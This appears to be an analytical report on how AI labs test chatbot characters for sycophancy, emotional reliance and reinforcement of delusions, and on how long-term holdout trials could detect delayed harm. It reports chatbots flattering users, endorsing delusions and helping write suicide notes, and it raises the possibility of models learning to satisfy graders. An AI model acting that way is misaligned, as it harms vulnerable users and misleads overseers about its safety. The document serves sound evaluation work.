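### Which early measures pointed the right way?

A lab choosing what to measure in the first week can compare early results in these studies with what the researchers found later.

| Early measure | Early result | Result after three or four weeks |
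|---|---|---|
| Engagingness after one chat (Kirk and colleagues) | Relationship-seeking AI 11 points ahead | Lead of 4 points, no gain in health |
| Separation distress after one week (Kirk and colleagues) | About 5 points higher | About 7 points higher |
| Choice after three short chats (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI | Lower satisfaction with social contact |
| Expected effort to feel understood by a friend or relative, after one chat (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Higher with sycophantic AI | Lower satisfaction with social contact |
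| Daily time (Fang and colleagues) | Higher with the engaging voice | No worse outcomes on average |

Ratings of the assistant's appeal were the worst guide to its later effects. In Kirk's trial, first impressions correctly predicted the direction of the later effect on appeal but overstated its size nearly three times. They also suggested a benefit that never appeared in people's health. Mood after a chat was misleading in the same way. In the sycophancy studies, people initially preferred the version that left them less satisfied with their friends.

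Asking whether the assistant was helpful was a better test in Kirk's trial, where people rated relationship-seeking and distant models as equally helpful from the start, matching the lack of any difference in health. It was less reliable in Ibrahim's trial, where participants found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one throughout. People have more trouble judging advice that tells them they are right than judging whether small talk is useful.

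The more promising early measures covered attachment and relationships with other people. Separation distress was already higher after a week. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to feel understood by someone close to them (d = 0.18) and felt less need to discuss the problem further (d = 0.26). In the three-week trial, the shift towards asking the AI for advice also appeared early and persisted. A launch test could easily include such questions. So far, though, the link between early and later results has been found only in the averages of different groups. Nobody has shown that individuals who give worrying answers in week one fare badly later, or that a character with a better score in week one leads to better lives.

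### A few hours of use, for pay

Because the researchers paid people to come back, they could not measure whether people would have come back anyway. In an ordinary A/B test, people can leave if they find a character tiresome, or talk to it for longer if they love it. In Kirk's trial, both kinds of people came back for sessions of 5 to 10 minutes. The fall in engagingness may therefore have affected retention more than the ratings suggest, or not at all.

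Participants also spent little time with the assistants. Kirk's participants spent at most three and a half hours with the assistant in a month. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, or about 13 hours in total. By comparison, Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks. If harm depends on whole evenings of conversation, these trials could not have produced it. Like other academic trials, they also had far too few participants to observe psychosis.

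A small average effect can hide harm that is much more common than psychosis. Suppose a relationship-seeking model lowered the emotional health of one person in 25 by a full standard deviation and affected nobody else. The average would fall by 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the interval that Kirk and colleagues reported for emotional health. Among a billion users, one in 25 would be 40 million people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy did not fall mainly on people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI, but they could have missed a group with a rarer vulnerability.

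Some consequences also take longer than a month to appear. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Participants in Ibrahim's trial said they were more inclined to act on advice from the sycophantic version. Someone who ended a friendship on an AI's advice in the third week might still feel relieved when she filled in the final survey, but miss her friend months later.

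## What do labs check now, and who decides when metrics and experts disagree?

In its post-mortem of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat faults of personality, reliability and honesty as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on imperfect measurements or expert judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It didn't say who would make the final decision, or how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

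According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI staff were already developing sycophancy tests when HH came out, and its failure made the work urgent. Anthropic had had such a test since 2022. OpenAI went back to GG, even though GG was also sycophantic, because an older version would have lost the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Measuring sycophancy in live traffic

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first major model to show how labs could use the new tests. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to the model's safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It then tested the finished models on a fixed set of messages likely to draw out flattery. On this test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040.

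OpenAI also measured sycophancy during early A/B tests by grading a random sample of replies to real users. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. The HH test lacked this kind of measurement, which lets a lab detect sycophancy in a popular model without waiting for complaints.

It isn't clear exactly how much flattery remained, because OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after the change. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI also didn't say whether it used the same grading software to reward GPT-5 in training and to test it afterward. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the grader, much as HH may have learned to earn thumbs-ups.

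OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports a reduction of more than 25% in poor replies during mental health emergencies compared with GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the reduction in flattery. A model that flatters users less can still respond badly to someone with a delusion, such as the belief that aircraft are stealing his thoughts.

### The October 2025 update

OpenAI worked on that problem with more than 170 clinicians. They helped write ideal replies and rate the models' answers, and they reviewed the company's definitions of good and bad responses. In October, OpenAI reported the results of an update to GPT-5 in three areas.

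| Area | Acceptable replies in automated test | Fewer bad replies, rated by clinicians | Fewer bad replies in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% | about 80% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |

The automated and real-traffic columns compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The difference between the columns is still a reason for caution. In the automated test of emotional reliance, bad replies fell by 94%, from 50% to 3%, but clinicians found a drop of only 42%.

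How OpenAI chose the test conversations could explain part of this. It built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so those models were bound to score poorly. A new model would probably do better on these cases even if it made just as many mistakes elsewhere. OpenAI warned in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that the tests were new and might change.

The update led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for every later release, so it now had metrics that could count against a launch.

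### What OpenAI did when the scores fell

The first such numbers came within weeks, for GPT-5.1 Instant, a November 2025 model that OpenAI described as more conversational than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that it did slightly worse than the October model on the fixed tests of mental health and emotional reliance. The A/B test also suggested that it did worse on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model, noted that it still beat the August version, and said it was investigating.

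This doesn't clearly break the May promise, because OpenAI had not promised to block every decline. GPT-5.1 Instant was worse than the October model but better than the August one, so the same results could support releasing it or blocking it, depending on which model it was compared with.

OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B measurements had wide error bars, because bad replies in sensitive conversations are rare and the tests are fairly small. Suppose, as an invented example, that each version answers a million messages. At the rate OpenAI reported in October, about 300 of each version's messages would show signs of emotional attachment. If the old version responds badly to 15 of these and the new one to 20, bad replies rise by a third. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 7 fewer bad replies to 17 more, so the lab couldn't tell whether the new version was worse.

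In March 2026, OpenAI added tests in which another model plays a vulnerable user. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the first results, and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results from the same tests two months later. Each score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Emotional reliance, March | Emotional reliance, May | Mental health, May | Self-harm, May |
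|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.5% | 97.6% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 95.2% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.2% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | not yet released | 96.3% | 99.9% | 91.3% |

The share of replies that broke the emotional reliance policy rose about sevenfold between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI says the change was not statistically significant. That is plausible, since GPT-5.2's score moved by 4 points between March and May, more than this 3.2-point rise. OpenAI cautions that its tests vary and that it uses the latest version of each older model. But a test that cannot distinguish a sevenfold increase from chance gives little assurance that a model is safe.

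Under Spotify's rule for guardrail metrics, such an uncertain result would not count as a pass. OpenAI published these scores without saying how much worsening it would accept.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also checked replies during online experiments and saw no increase in bad replies about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. The results for GPT-5.3 had been similar two months earlier. Its self-harm scores fell in both the standard and simulated tests, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies online. OpenAI released both models and said it would investigate why the offline and online results differed.

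These decisions were better informed than the one about HH, because the online data measured unsafe replies as well as popularity. But to offset a warning from offline tests, they still relied on live tests, which OpenAI had described as imprecise for rare events.

Meanwhile, OpenAI stopped including sycophancy figures in these reports. It published none for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.3 Instant, and its GPT-5.5 Instant card has no section on sycophancy. The company may still measure it internally, but outsiders cannot use these cards to check whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted as OpenAI made later models warmer.

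OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas with simulated users. It also improved in all six categories of a test for users under 18, including emotional reliance. The following month, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both findings could be right, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still not be good enough.

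OpenAI has also begun to test for less extreme situations. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open benchmark made with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, covering everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, has sections on both this benchmark and the simulated users. Testing everyday situations matters for character because an assistant that always takes the user's side in a quarrel may do harm even when no one is in crisis.

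### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic still publishes a sycophancy score. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 defines sycophancy as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Automated auditors rated each model from 1 to 10, where lower is better, in about 4,000 investigations. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77.

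The difference is small, and the published averages come without confidence intervals. A low average can also hide rare but serious failures. If 99 of 100 investigations scored 1.5 and the other scored 10, the average would still be about 1.6. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Claude often became riskier as users asked for confirmation and received it. Because the definition says "unprompted", a strict reading might exclude Claude's confirming replies.

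Meta's report on its chat models listed no check on dependence or false beliefs, but it covers only entertainment characters up to March 2025 and doesn't show what Meta checks elsewhere or now. Companies also define and score these behaviours differently, so their results are hard to compare. The best comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta therefore comes from outsiders who tested all their models with the same simulated users.

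### How to build a simulated user

A tester writes a persona, such as a lonely student who has slept badly and begins to see hidden patterns in the news. One language model plays the student and talks to the assistant being tested. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and marks particular behaviours using written criteria that clinicians may have helped draft.

In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), the simulated user spends the first three turns on an everyday task or on general feelings of loneliness, curiosity or anxiety. In turns four to six, the user raises early delusional ideas and looks for validation. This build-up makes the test harder than a single strange question, because each message may seem reasonable after the one before it.

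Some tests fix the whole conversation in advance and grade only the assistant's last reply. In OpenAI's newer tests, the simulated user reacts to what the assistant writes, and the judge grades every reply. The result is:

score = replies that comply with policy / all replies by the assistant

A high score can still mean that many conversations contain a bad reply. Suppose 99% of replies comply and each conversation has 50 replies. If violations occur independently, 39% of conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). If they cluster, fewer conversations will be affected, but those will contain more violations on average. Clustering is likely, because Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots tend to keep endorsing a delusion once they have started. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that two conversations with almost the same overall level of a behaviour could develop very differently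 from turn to turn, which an average would hide.

Another objection comes from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), who complained in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental health tests check only whether a reply violated a policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. An assistant could pass by reciting a hotline number in every reply, even if the user felt dismissed and stopped mentioning his beliefs.

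### Transluce's 50,000 conversations

The largest independent test so far comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models, including models from all four companies. The simulated users showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

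GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, depending on the model. This is good evidence that labs can reduce the behaviour substantially, but some current models still do it in about a third of these deliberately difficult conversations.

Many of the remaining problems arose when the assistant treated a person's situation as a practical task. Some models helped write farewell notes or stories about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about their own death. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says models often miss the distress behind such requests and help anyway.

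The conversations were much shorter than the worst real ones. They averaged about 20 messages each, including the user's (a million messages across 50,000 conversations), while Allan Brooks's transcript from three weeks ran to more than a million words. Length matters because an assistant may become less careful as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media tested GPT-5 that October and found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges.

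Other researchers have varied the length of the conversation. Futurism describes a test in which models responded to simulated delusional users after no earlier conversation, some, or a great deal. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all came out as high-risk. 404 Media reports that in a similar test, the safer models became more cautious as the chats grew longer. Long conversations therefore do not necessarily make an assistant worse, but a test of 20 messages may not show whether a given model will get better or worse.

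Testers also have to choose between the consumer app and the API, the programming interface that gives developers access to the same model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the two, while Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with sources of help. These findings are compatible, because an app's replies can differ a lot from the API's without being safer on average. But a lab that tests only the API may miss effects of the app's memory or instructions.

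### Do the scores predict harm?

Researchers have checked simulated tests against real life in several ways. Transluce compared its automated judges with human labels, and used anonymised data on real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to make its simulated users more realistic. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, included a study in which clinicians annotated the conversations. Such checks can show that the judge correctly labels harmful replies and that the simulated users write somewhat like real ones.

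None of this work followed real users to see whether the models with worse scores left more people deluded or dependent. The closest evidence on outcomes is that GPT-4o did badly in these tests and also appears in many reports of real crises. This evidence is weak because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, and a widely used model would appear in many reports even if it were no more dangerous than others.

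OpenAI's measurements in live traffic are more realistic because they come from real users, but they too cover the assistant's replies rather than what happens to the person afterwards. A lab can reasonably block a model for reinforcing delusions in simulation, because it doesn't need a long study to know that this behaviour is bad. It has less reason to assume that cutting the rate of such replies from 4% to 2% would halve the number of people harmed, or that a passing score rules out delayed harm.

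### Growth targets and expert judgement

Commercial targets create pressure in the other direction. In October 2025, the month of the mental health update, OpenAI set its goal of 5% more daily users. Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, the same alarm OpenAI had used that spring for the sycophancy crisis.

In his "code red" memo that December, Sam Altman called for "better use of user signals". *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces the Wall Street Journal's report on the memo. The signals included one-click feedback and users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. As an example of what he wanted, Altman gave doing well on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote, so it rewards appeal much as those signals do.

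People who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that engineers kept relying on such signals because the model was so popular, even though some staff had warned early on that overusing them could make it unsafe. The December memo called for more use of a method that OpenAI knew had contributed to the April failure.

OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing. It also defends return visits as a measure of usefulness and calls its aim "healthy engagement".

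Both replies have some merit. User feedback can reveal wrong answers and needless refusals. A growth target is also compatible with safety if the company pursues it by making the assistant faster or more accurate. But return visits alone cannot show whether engagement is healthy, and "balance" is not a decision rule. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives user signals, or what happens when those signals favour a model that its experts oppose.

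The few known disagreements suggest that executives decide. They went ahead with HH despite the Model Behavior team's concerns. According to the Journal, they also overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release in December 2025, though the report does not mention a safety objection. OpenAI has also set up a council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction. It planned to consult them on questions such as how erotic conversations might affect users, but an advisory role does not by itself give the council power to stop a launch.

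There is no published case of OpenAI withholding a popular model because experts disliked its character. It may have done so privately, since companies rarely announce models they decide not to release. Some safeguards also create no conflict between metrics and experts. When OpenAI tested summaries that carry warning signs from one part of a user's history to another, people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries, which makes such a safeguard easy to adopt. The May promise matters most when users clearly prefer the version that experts want to stop.

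### What regulators ask for

Regulators have asked about this kind of testing more than they have required it. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company), to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The commission asked how the companies test and monitor for harm before and after release, especially harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. The orders could reveal internal launch tests, but they didn't specify what companies should measure or what result would be acceptable.

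Since January 2026, California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has required operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

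The law, as passed in 2025, does not require a company to test a new character for sycophancy, emotional reliance or reinforced delusions before launch. The annual count of referrals would not reveal these problems either, because someone happily discussing a false discovery with an assistant may never mention suicide. A company could meet these duties and still release a model as flattering as HH.

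## How should a character change be tested on users for delayed harm?

No AI company has published a full method for finding out whether a new character harms people months later. A lab could assemble one from existing methods from online platforms, drug trials and academic studies. The table lists the steps and what companies have publicly done, though some may do more in private.

| Step | Industry use |
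|---|---|
| Name the harms and acceptable margins in advance | Spotify does this for product metrics; only proposed for harm to users |
| Assign people, not conversations, for months | Pandora and others have done it; only proposed for an assistant's character |
| Keep a small group on a fixed, acceptable old version | Common for product features; only proposed for character |
| Count the users affected | OpenAI has estimated the total for ChatGPT; comparing two characters this way is only proposed |
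| Survey people later, including those who left | Academic trials have followed people up; only proposed for launches |
| Widen the release in stages, with stopping rules | Standard for product and technical faults; only proposed for delayed harm |
| Give both groups the same model at the end | Google did this with ads; only proposed for assistants |

### Choosing the harms and the margin

Before the test, the lab writes down which harms it will look for, how it will recognise them and how large an increase would block the release. Staff who make these choices after seeing the results can pick whichever measure looks fine, or dismiss a rise in crises as small because daily use grew a lot. Drug trials likewise use some outcomes to measure benefit and others to measure safety. For a change of character, the harms might include signs of psychosis or mania, emotional reliance, lost contact with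 friends and decisions people later regret.

A non-inferiority test suits these outcomes because it puts the burden of proof on the new version. Suppose that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, and the lab will accept an increase of less than a tenth of that rate. If the two versions are in fact equally safe, the number of users needed in each group is:

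n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the base rate of 0.0007 and m is the margin of 0.00007. The 1.645 is for a one-sided 5% test, in which a version that is worse by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 is for 80% power, meaning an equally safe version has an 80% chance of passing. The result is about 1.8 million users per group.

At that size, the lab would expect about 1,260 affected users in the control group, and the margin would be 126 more. If the treatment group had 1,300, the upper limit for the increase would be about 123, and the new version would pass. If it had 1,310, the upper limit would be about 133, and the new version would fail. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, because even an increase of 50 could easily be due to chance, and a hurried team might read that result as proof of safety.

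| Margin, as a share of the base rate | Extra affected users per 100,000 | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 71,000 |
| 20% | 14 | 441,000 |
| 10% | 7 | 1.8 million |
| 5% | 3.5 | 7.1 million |

Testing for more common signs requires fewer users. OpenAI estimates that other mental health signs appear in up to 0.15% of weekly users, according to *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* (Becker's Behavioral Health). At that rate, a 10% margin would require about 820,000 users per group.

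The lab can't derive the margin from statistics. With a billion weekly users, even a 10% margin would allow almost 70,000 more people a week to show these signs. If the assistant causes only a tenth of all cases, that margin would also allow the number it causes to nearly double. People who are not responsible for growth, including clinicians, should therefore set the margin and publish their reasons.

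When a new version has to pass guardrails for several harms, Schultzberg and colleagues show that each test needs more power but doesn't need to be stricter. With five independent harms and 80% power for each, a safe version would pass all five tests only a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Raising the power of each test to 96% brings that chance back to at least 80%, but increases the required sample from 1.8 million to about 3.3 million.

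### Assigning people for months

The lab should assign each user to one version of the assistant and keep them on it for months. If it assigned each conversation separately, one version might tell a user that his theory was brilliant and the other might tell him it was wrong. The lab then couldn't separate their effects on what he did months later.

The groups should also include people who are inactive when the test begins, since short tests tend to miss them, as Sigerson and colleagues note. New customers are especially informative because they have no habits or stored memories from the old version.

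Some mixing is unavoidable, since people have second accounts or use the assistant without logging in. Suppose 10% of each group in effect gets the other group's version. A real 10% rise in harm would then look like an 8% rise. This is more dangerous in a non-inferiority test, where it makes a harmful version more likely to pass, than in an ordinary test, where it makes a benefit harder to prove. The lab should estimate the amount of mixing and enlarge the test or tighten the margin to compensate. It should also keep counting people in their original group after they quit or change settings, because those who leave may be the ones the new version hurt.

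An assistant's memory is part of what the lab is testing, so the lab should let each version write and read its own memories during the test. For example, if the new version saves a note that the user is a misunderstood genius, that note will influence later conversations. Both groups begin with memories from the old version, but random assignment makes these similar on average.

### Keeping an acceptable old version

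After the wider release, the lab keeps a small holdout group of users on an old version. Without them, it would have no obvious group to compare against, which was OpenAI's position after the HH rollout. The old version must stay fixed so that gradual drift shows up. It must also pass current safety tests, which is why GG would have been a poor choice.

Spotify's holdouts usually contain 1% to 5% of users, but a large lab could hold out a much smaller share. If it compares the holdout with tens of millions of people on the new version, almost all the chance error comes from the smaller group. The holdout in the worked example then needs only about 900,000 people, less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

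The burden of a long holdout is still a serious objection. Engineers have to keep the old model running and compatible with new features, and its users miss improvements. Datadog, which sells experimentation software, notes that companies often have to maintain old code for a quarter or more and must set up the holdout before making the changes they want to measure. Running an old model for months is feasible, though. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying customers for six months after making GPT-5 the default. Those customers had chosen GPT-4o, so they could not serve as a control group, but OpenAI had already taken on much of the burden of maintaining one.

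A more serious objection is that a holdout can deny people protection. TikTok had built a safeguard to break up streams of harmful videos, but switched it off for 10% of its US users to measure the effect. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that this group contained roughly 15 million people. TikTok randomly selected Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old, for the group in January 2022. His account showed him thousands of videos about sadness, hopelessness and suicide, and he killed himself within a month. A confidential company document described the decision as a balance between safety and "the ability to measure impact on DAU" (daily active users).

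Nobody can know whether the safeguard would have saved him. But TikTok believed it reduced a serious risk, and withheld it from children partly to learn how much it would reduce engagement. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice. They asked TikTok whether it had assessed the risk beforehand or considered leaving out minors, which metrics it had used, and who had approved the test. A lab should be able to answer these questions in writing before it creates a holdout.

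Safety fixes should therefore reach everyone at once, including the holdout. Spotify says most organisations exempt some changes from holdouts, such as bug fixes and legal requirements. If a fix can't be added to the old model, the lab can send sensitive conversations from both groups to its safest model, or end the holdout. Either choice weakens the comparison. A fix that reduces crises in both groups may also hide some of the difference between the two characters, so the lab should record when it released the fix and analyse the periods before and after separately.

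### Holdouts for one change or many

A holdout can measure the effect of one change or of a whole series. To test one change, a company withholds it from perhaps 1% of users for several months, while all users get every other update. The difference between the two groups is then the lasting effect of that change, as in Pinterest's test of badges.

This is harder to arrange for an assistant's character, because a new model usually changes the character, knowledge and skills together. To isolate the effect of character, the lab would have to train two versions of each later model, one with the old character and one with the new. Using a system prompt to imitate the old character would be cheaper but less faithful.

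In a cumulative holdout, the group stays on the old version through many releases. Comparing it with other users shows the combined effect of everything the company has changed, but not which release caused it. As GrowthBook explains, the comparison also includes the effects of failed experiments, since users outside the holdout may have taken part in them. Datadog describes a design that removes those effects by adding a group that gets only the successful changes.

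A lab could combine the two approaches by leaving a small group behind at each release. In an invented example, version 0 is the fixed standard and the lab then releases versions 1, 2 and 3. After six months, the number of affected users per 100,000 is:

| Version the group stayed on | Affected users per 100,000 | Rise from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | |
| 1 | 71 | 1 |
| 2 | 77 | 6 |
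| 3 | 78 | 1 |

No single release caused a rise above the margin of 7, but together they added 8. Comparing version 3 with version 0 shows this combined rise, and the groups in between suggest that version 2 caused most of it. With 1.8 million people in each group, the standard error of each difference is about 3, so version 2's rise of 6 is fairly clear, while the other two rises of 1 could be chance. The drawback is that the lab has to run four models at once.

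Holdouts also become outdated. Spotify recommends releasing the group from time to time and starting again, because the old version eventually differs too much from the current product to be a useful comparison. For character, starting again would remove the baseline for measuring any drift so far. The lab can avoid this by starting a new holdout before it ends the old one and comparing the two while they overlap.

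The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* makes the most ambitious proposal for holdouts, for the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. It recommends that platforms run holdouts continuously for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and have an independent auditor check them. It also recommends that platforms measure and disclose harm to groups at particular risk. The same requirements would suit AI assistants. Publication would matter most, because only the company now sees the results of its own tests.

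### Counting affected users without reading everyone's messages

A test for delayed harm should count people in trouble, not bad replies. OpenAI already has written definitions for recognising such users, which it used for its 0.07% estimate. The missing step is to compare how many users are in trouble among groups that have used different characters for months.

The software needs to follow each person over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is similar, but the first person may only be exploring the subject while the second may be getting worse. OpenAI calls recognising "risk that only becomes clear over time" a difficult, long-term challenge.

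Clinicians should then check the conversations that the software flags, since most flags for rare conditions are false alarms. At first they should see only the user's messages, because the assistant's tone would reveal which version the user had, and a clinician who disliked flattery might judge users of the flattering version to be more ill. The lab should also count people who showed signs of illness before the test separately from new cases, because a character might worsen existing illness without causing new cases.

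All this requires analysing private conversations for signs of mental illness, which many users would find intrusive. Mitchell and colleagues suggest protecting people with local differential privacy, in which software adds random errors to each person's data before the company receives it. For rare harms, this protection requires far more users. If the software gave each user's flag a 5% chance of being wrong, false flags would far outnumber the real cases, which make up 0.07% of users, and the worked example would need about 150 million users per group instead of 1.8 million.

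Adding the random errors to group totals would require far fewer extra users. If the errors typically changed each total of about 1,260 by 10, the test would need about 8% more users. This method protects people when the company publishes or shares its results, but not from the company itself, which already stores their conversations. The company would still have to limit which staff can read flagged messages, delete its working copies after the test and keep the flags away from advertising and product teams.

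### Asking people later

Messages contain only what people choose to type, so someone may never tell the assistant that she has stopped seeing her sister. The lab should therefore survey random samples from both groups after, say, one, three and six months, emailing those who have stopped using the product.

Leaving those people out can reverse the result. In the invented example below, the lab measures wellbeing on a 100-point scale.

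| Group | Still using it | Wellbeing of users | Wellbeing of leavers | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95% | 59 | 50 | 58.6 |
| New version | 90% | 60 | 40 | 58.0 |

A survey of current users would favour the new version by one point. Including everyone shows that it left people slightly worse off.

Surveys need far fewer people than counts of rare crises do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a lab would need about 1,600 answers from each group. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a social media feed experiment that changed polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take about 17,000 answers per group. If one person in ten responds, the lab would have to invite 170,000 people per group. The same experiment had wellbeing as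 a preregistered outcome and found no significant change, so researchers can make wellbeing a formal outcome of a feed test even when they have no reason to expect an improvement.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend questionnaires that psychologists have already validated, such as those on loneliness or dependence. They warn against relying on software that estimates a person's mental state from their writing, because a person can have a symptom without writing about it. But a man who believes he has made a historic discovery may report excellent wellbeing on a questionnaire. Questions about events are harder to distort, so the lab could ask how much he slept last week, whether he has made a large financial decision and whether anyone close to him has said they are worried.

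*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, goes further and calls for an optional mode that developers train and judge on long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them. Users who agreed to follow-up would answer questions days or weeks later about regret and progress towards their goals. Developers would repeat the same evaluations after every major update and publish any change in how readily the assistant agrees with people.

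Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be noisy and intrusive, but reply that companies already train on engagement, which also shapes people's lives, without checking the consequences. They answer the charge of paternalism by letting users overrule the assistant or switch the mode off. These are reasonable answers for people who choose the mode. Volunteers probably differ from other users, so to learn whether the mode works, a company could randomly decide which volunteers get it now and which wait three months.

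But an optional mode cannot replace tests of the default character, because someone who thinks the assistant is helping him expose a conspiracy is unlikely to ask it to challenge him more. Anderson and colleagues also suggest that developers could eventually use validated follow-ups in training. Developers who do this should keep some questions out of training, or the model may learn to get good survey answers from users instead of producing good outcomes.

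### Widening the release and deciding when to stop

Most online companies already release changes gradually. According to Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, LinkedIn starts with a small share of users to limit the damage from a fault, then moves to an even split, which gives the most precise measurement. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month afterwards. They report that nobody learned anything from many of these long holdouts, and advise companies to run them only to answer a clear question.

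Xu and colleagues also warn against keeping a test small for too long. A change that cuts revenue by 1% would cost LinkedIn more in two weeks at 10% of users, when the company probably wouldn't notice the loss, than in two days at 50%, when it would. This reasoning works for harm that appears immediately. If a harm takes six weeks to appear and the lab expands the test to half of its users after two, the users it adds will have had the new character for a month before the first warning. The length of each stage should depend on how long the harm takes to develop.

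A large lab might begin with 50,000 people in each group for a few weeks. It would expect about 35 affected users in the control group, so it would probably notice if the new character doubled that number, but not if it raised it by 20%. If nothing alarming happened, the lab could expand to about 2 million people per group for three to six months, then release the character to everyone except the holdout.

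The lab should need less evidence to stop the test for harm than to shorten it for benefit, and strong engagement figures should never shorten it. Many drug trials have an independent committee that reviews results during the trial and can recommend ending it. A lab could give a similar committee the power to pause enrolment whenever a monthly check finds more harm among users of the new version at the 5% level. Over six checks, a safe version would trigger a pause about one time in seven. That is tolerable when the pause is short and clinicians use it to review the cases.

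Companies that release models every few weeks will object to waiting six months. They could reduce the delay by separating changes in character from changes in ability. With that separation, OpenAI could have gone back further than GG without losing the March update's other improvements. Small changes that pass tests with simulated users could also ship sooner than a major change of personality.

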